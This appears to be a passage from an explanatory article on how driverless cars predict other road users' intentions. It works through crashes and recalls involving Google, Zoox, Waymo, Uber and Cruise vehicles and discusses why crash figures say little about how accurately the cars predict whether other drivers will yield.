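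Jia and colleagues don't report travel times, so the results don't show how much of the extra safety came from driving more slowly. The car also followed a fixed path and could change only its speed, while the other road users repeated their recorded movements. On a separate score that combined risk and speed, where lower is safer, the planner that limited speed based on where hidden road users could reach scored 0.30, compared with 0.68 for the full risk map. Jia and colleagues suggest this planner's cautious speeds explain the result.

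The risk map doesn't provide a guarantee like that of RSS. Risk is one cost among several in the planner, so a strong enough preference for progress or smooth driving can outweigh it. The map also depends on the designers' assumptions about where hidden vehicles might be and how fast and aggressively they might drive.

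## Crashes and recalls in which a driverless car misjudged others

Researchers can look up what another driver meant to do in a simulation, but after a crash on a public road they depend on what investigators and operators disclose about the car's prediction. Operators in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and in several of these recall reports the operator blames a wrong prediction about another road user. Such a recall often takes no cars off the road, because the operator owns the whole fleet and may have updated the software before filing. The cases show which facts a car lacked or misjudged, but the operators do not disclose in these reports whether their software used an MDP.

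### A bus that kept going

On 14 February 2016, a Google test car driving itself along a busy road in Mountain View, California, stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. According to the accident report, quoted in Dezeen's *Google's self-driving vehicle crashes with bus in California*, the light ahead turned green, traffic in the lane continued past the car, and a public bus approached from behind. To get round the sandbags, the car had to move into the path of that traffic, much as in a merge.

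The car had detected the bus but "predicted that it would yield to us because we were ahead of ...", according to a Google statement recorded in the AI Incident Database. The bus kept going at about 15 mph, and the car drove into its side at about 2 mph.

The software had no information about the bus driver's intention. The test driver in the Google car, who could have intervened, was watching the bus in a mirror and also wrongly expected it to slow down or stop. Google said that human drivers misunderstand one another in this way every day.

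Google then changed its software so its cars would treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield, according to Business Insider India's *Google's self-driving cars learned an important lesson about driving near buses* (2016). This change gives the car a different starting belief for each type of vehicle but no new evidence about the particular driver, though it can still help. In the worked merge, one yielding response to a nudge was enough when 70% of drivers yielded. If only 40% of bus drivers yielded, the same response would raise the belief to 86%, short of the 91% needed, so the car would have to wait for a second yielding response.

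### A car that stopped after all

Nine years later, a robotaxi made the opposite mistake. On 8 April 2025, an empty vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's driverless-car company, was on the road in Las Vegas when a passenger car approached slowly from the side. The robotaxi expected the car to continue, so it slowed down and steered to the right, as Claims Journal (2025) reports. The other driver instead stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two vehicles collided, injuring nobody.

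Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) traced the crash to an "inaccurately confident prediction". The error could occur when a car crept out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. The robotaxi might plan its path assuming the car would pull out, and then be unable to respond in time when it didn't.

Here too, the car could not observe the other driver's intention. A driver who means to pull out and one who is only edging forward to see the road may move the same way at first. Assuming that others will refuse to yield was safe in the simulated merges of Kruse and colleagues, where the car could accelerate and get ahead. In Las Vegas, the robotaxi steered based on that assumption and crashed into a driver who yielded.

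Zoox's word "confident" suggests that the robotaxi underestimated its own uncertainty as well as misjudging the other driver. A car that sees a 60% chance of the driver pulling out and a 40% chance of the driver stopping has good reason to look for a path that is safe either way, but it has much less reason if it puts the chance of pulling out at 99%. The planners Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested that used a single average estimate of each driver had a similar weakness.

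Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph but didn't explain why. Braking distance is a likely reason. Braking firmly at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and about 13 metres from 30 mph. At the lower speed, it may still have room to correct a wrong prediction after the other driver stops.

Zoox paused its driverless service, and two days after the crash it resumed service in areas where its vehicles stayed below 40 mph. By 17 April it had updated all 270 affected vehicles. Its report describes the remedy only as a software update that addresses the issue, so outsiders can't tell whether Zoox changed the prediction, the confidence attached to it, or the way the planner used it.

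### A new prediction method and stopped school buses

A prediction about intention can also cause trouble when the right action doesn't depend on it. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, whatever the bus driver plans to do next. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

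The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the behaviour but no collisions. It identified the first event through its own monitoring. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. That event led to no citation, so it might never have been discovered without the company's logs.

Waymo fixed this by updating the software so that it no longer ranks getting out of another vehicle's way above staying still for a school bus. The filing also lists other improvements around school buses, but not a return to the earlier prediction method. The rule about making way had been in the software before the August release without causing this behaviour. Testing a new predictor only on how well it forecasts other vehicles' movements might therefore miss the problem, because the error appears when the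 rest of the software acts on the forecast.

### A pedestrian whose history disappeared

The best-documented case of lost history is the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car was driving itself at about 45 mph at night, with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit her at about 39 mph. She died at the scene. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted her movements.

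The software first labelled each object as a vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted several possible paths for the object, based on the usual goal of objects with that label and the positions where the car had already detected it. If the label changed, the software stopped using the positions it had detected before the change. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it assumed the object would stay where it was.

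| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
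| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car tracked the woman for more than five seconds, long enough for her movement to show that she was crossing the road. But the software kept changing how it classified her, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. It behaved much like a memoryless policy, even though the car had recorded them.

This delay left the car too little room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop, given the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. When it predicted that she would be in its lane, 1.2 seconds before impact, it needed about 40 metres and had only about 22.

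Keeping the history might not have been enough by itself. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had stayed the same long enough for the software to use a fraction of a second of tracking history, but it still predicted that the woman would move along the next lane, because it assumed that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave the woman that label. A longer record of her sideways movement would have helped only if the software had let it outweigh the assumption that she was following a lane.

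Several other failures contributed to the crash. The software suppressed braking for a second after recognising an emergency, to guard against false alarms. It was also designed not to use emergency braking if that would soften a collision but not prevent it. The operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone, looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

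Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with that system switched on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of the simulations, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. It also allowed maximum braking to reduce the severity of a crash, made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving, and put a second operator in each car. Because Uber made all these changes together, the case can't show how much keeping the history improved safety.

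### The hidden front half of a bus

A driverless car can also store its past observations and rely on them too much. On 23 March 2023 in San Francisco, an articulated bus pulled out of a stop ahead of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The bus had two sections joined by a flexible connection. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one.

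The bus then slowed down. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and the rear section would follow it. The car started braking too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls*. The company called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable".

In this case of occlusion, the car already knew about the hidden front section of the bus. Remembering it was sensible, but the car needed to update that memory when it detected the rear section braking. The two sections are connected, so the front must slow when the rear does. A correct belief update would have made the front section's continued forward motion very unlikely.

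A software release on 12 January 2023 had introduced the faulty behaviour. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash and determined that the same error would not recur. Its recall report identifies the new release but does not describe how the software now treats hidden sections.

### Closed lanes and a police roadblock on the freeway

Freeways and their ramps are where a driverless car most needs to judge whether other drivers will let it in. In November 2025, Waymo became the first robotaxi company to offer freeway rides, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Waymo has since recalled its fleet twice over freeway driving, but neither recall concerns a failed merge or a wrong prediction about another driver.

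The first recall followed 13 events in spring 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six in Phoenix, where cars drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The signs and cones were there for the sensors to detect, so the failures did not depend on information that only another driver had.

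Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car suspects it may be in one. It also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The second recall covers all 4,488 vehicles in the fleet. Waymo is keeping them off freeways while it works on a permanent fix.

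Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these 24 events, but that is only limited evidence of safety. Even if the events were independent, this record would be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 12% per event, at the 95% confidence level. Seven of the events happened on one day in one area, so they weren't independent, and the evidence is weaker still.

One event in November comes closer to misjudging other road users. California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Highway 280 with a rolling roadblock, in which police vehicles hold back everyone behind them. A Waymo car tried to pass them and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. To respond correctly, a car has to distinguish officers deliberately holding traffic back from vehicles that are merely slow. But Waymo has not published what the car predicted, so it is not confirmed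 that the car misread the officers' intention. The same is true of the cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, for which Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day as the second freeway recall.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

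### Crash figures without merge figures

Waymo says that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Rivers repeats this figure without giving the mileage behind it, the human drivers used for comparison, or a separate result for freeways. A reader needs all three to judge how safely the cars merge. Suppose human drivers on the same routes would have had 2% of their serious crashes on freeways and the rest on city streets. A fleet with 96% fewer serious crashes than those drivers on city streets, but only 46% fewer on freeways, would still have 95% fewer overall.

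Even a reliable crash figure for freeways would reflect many causes. A robotaxi doesn't get drunk or look at a phone, so it could crash less often than people do even if it is worse at recognising who will yield. To isolate the effect of hidden intentions, an operator would have to compare the same car with and without its estimates of what others will do. Researchers can do this in simulation, but an operator could hardly try it on a freeway with passengers aboard.

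Other drivers can also misjudge a driverless car and hit it, and a count of only the crashes the car causes would leave these out. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car, 25 times from behind, according to the NTSB. Some of those drivers may have been inattentive. Others may have expected the test car to move off or keep its speed as a person would have done, but the totals don't distinguish between the two.

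Crash reports are also a poor measure of how accurate a car's predictions usually are. Suppose a car estimates a 99.9% chance that each of 1,000 drivers will yield, and 999 do. Its estimates are accurate, but only the one driver who didn't yield might lead to a crash report. If 50 drivers refused to yield, the car would be badly overconfident, but hard braking might limit most of those cases to near misses that nobody outside the company hears about. NHTSA's standing order on automated vehicles requires operators to report crashes, not every failed prediction.

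In their recall filings, Waymo and Zoox both acknowledge that their software predicts what other road users will do, but they don't list the behaviours it considers, the probabilities it assigns or how it chooses a gap when merging. The NTSB could describe Uber's method in more detail because the company gave investigators a full set of data from the car. For merging, the most useful disclosure would be a count of all attempts and, for each one, the car's estimate of how likely the other driver was to yield and whether that driver did.
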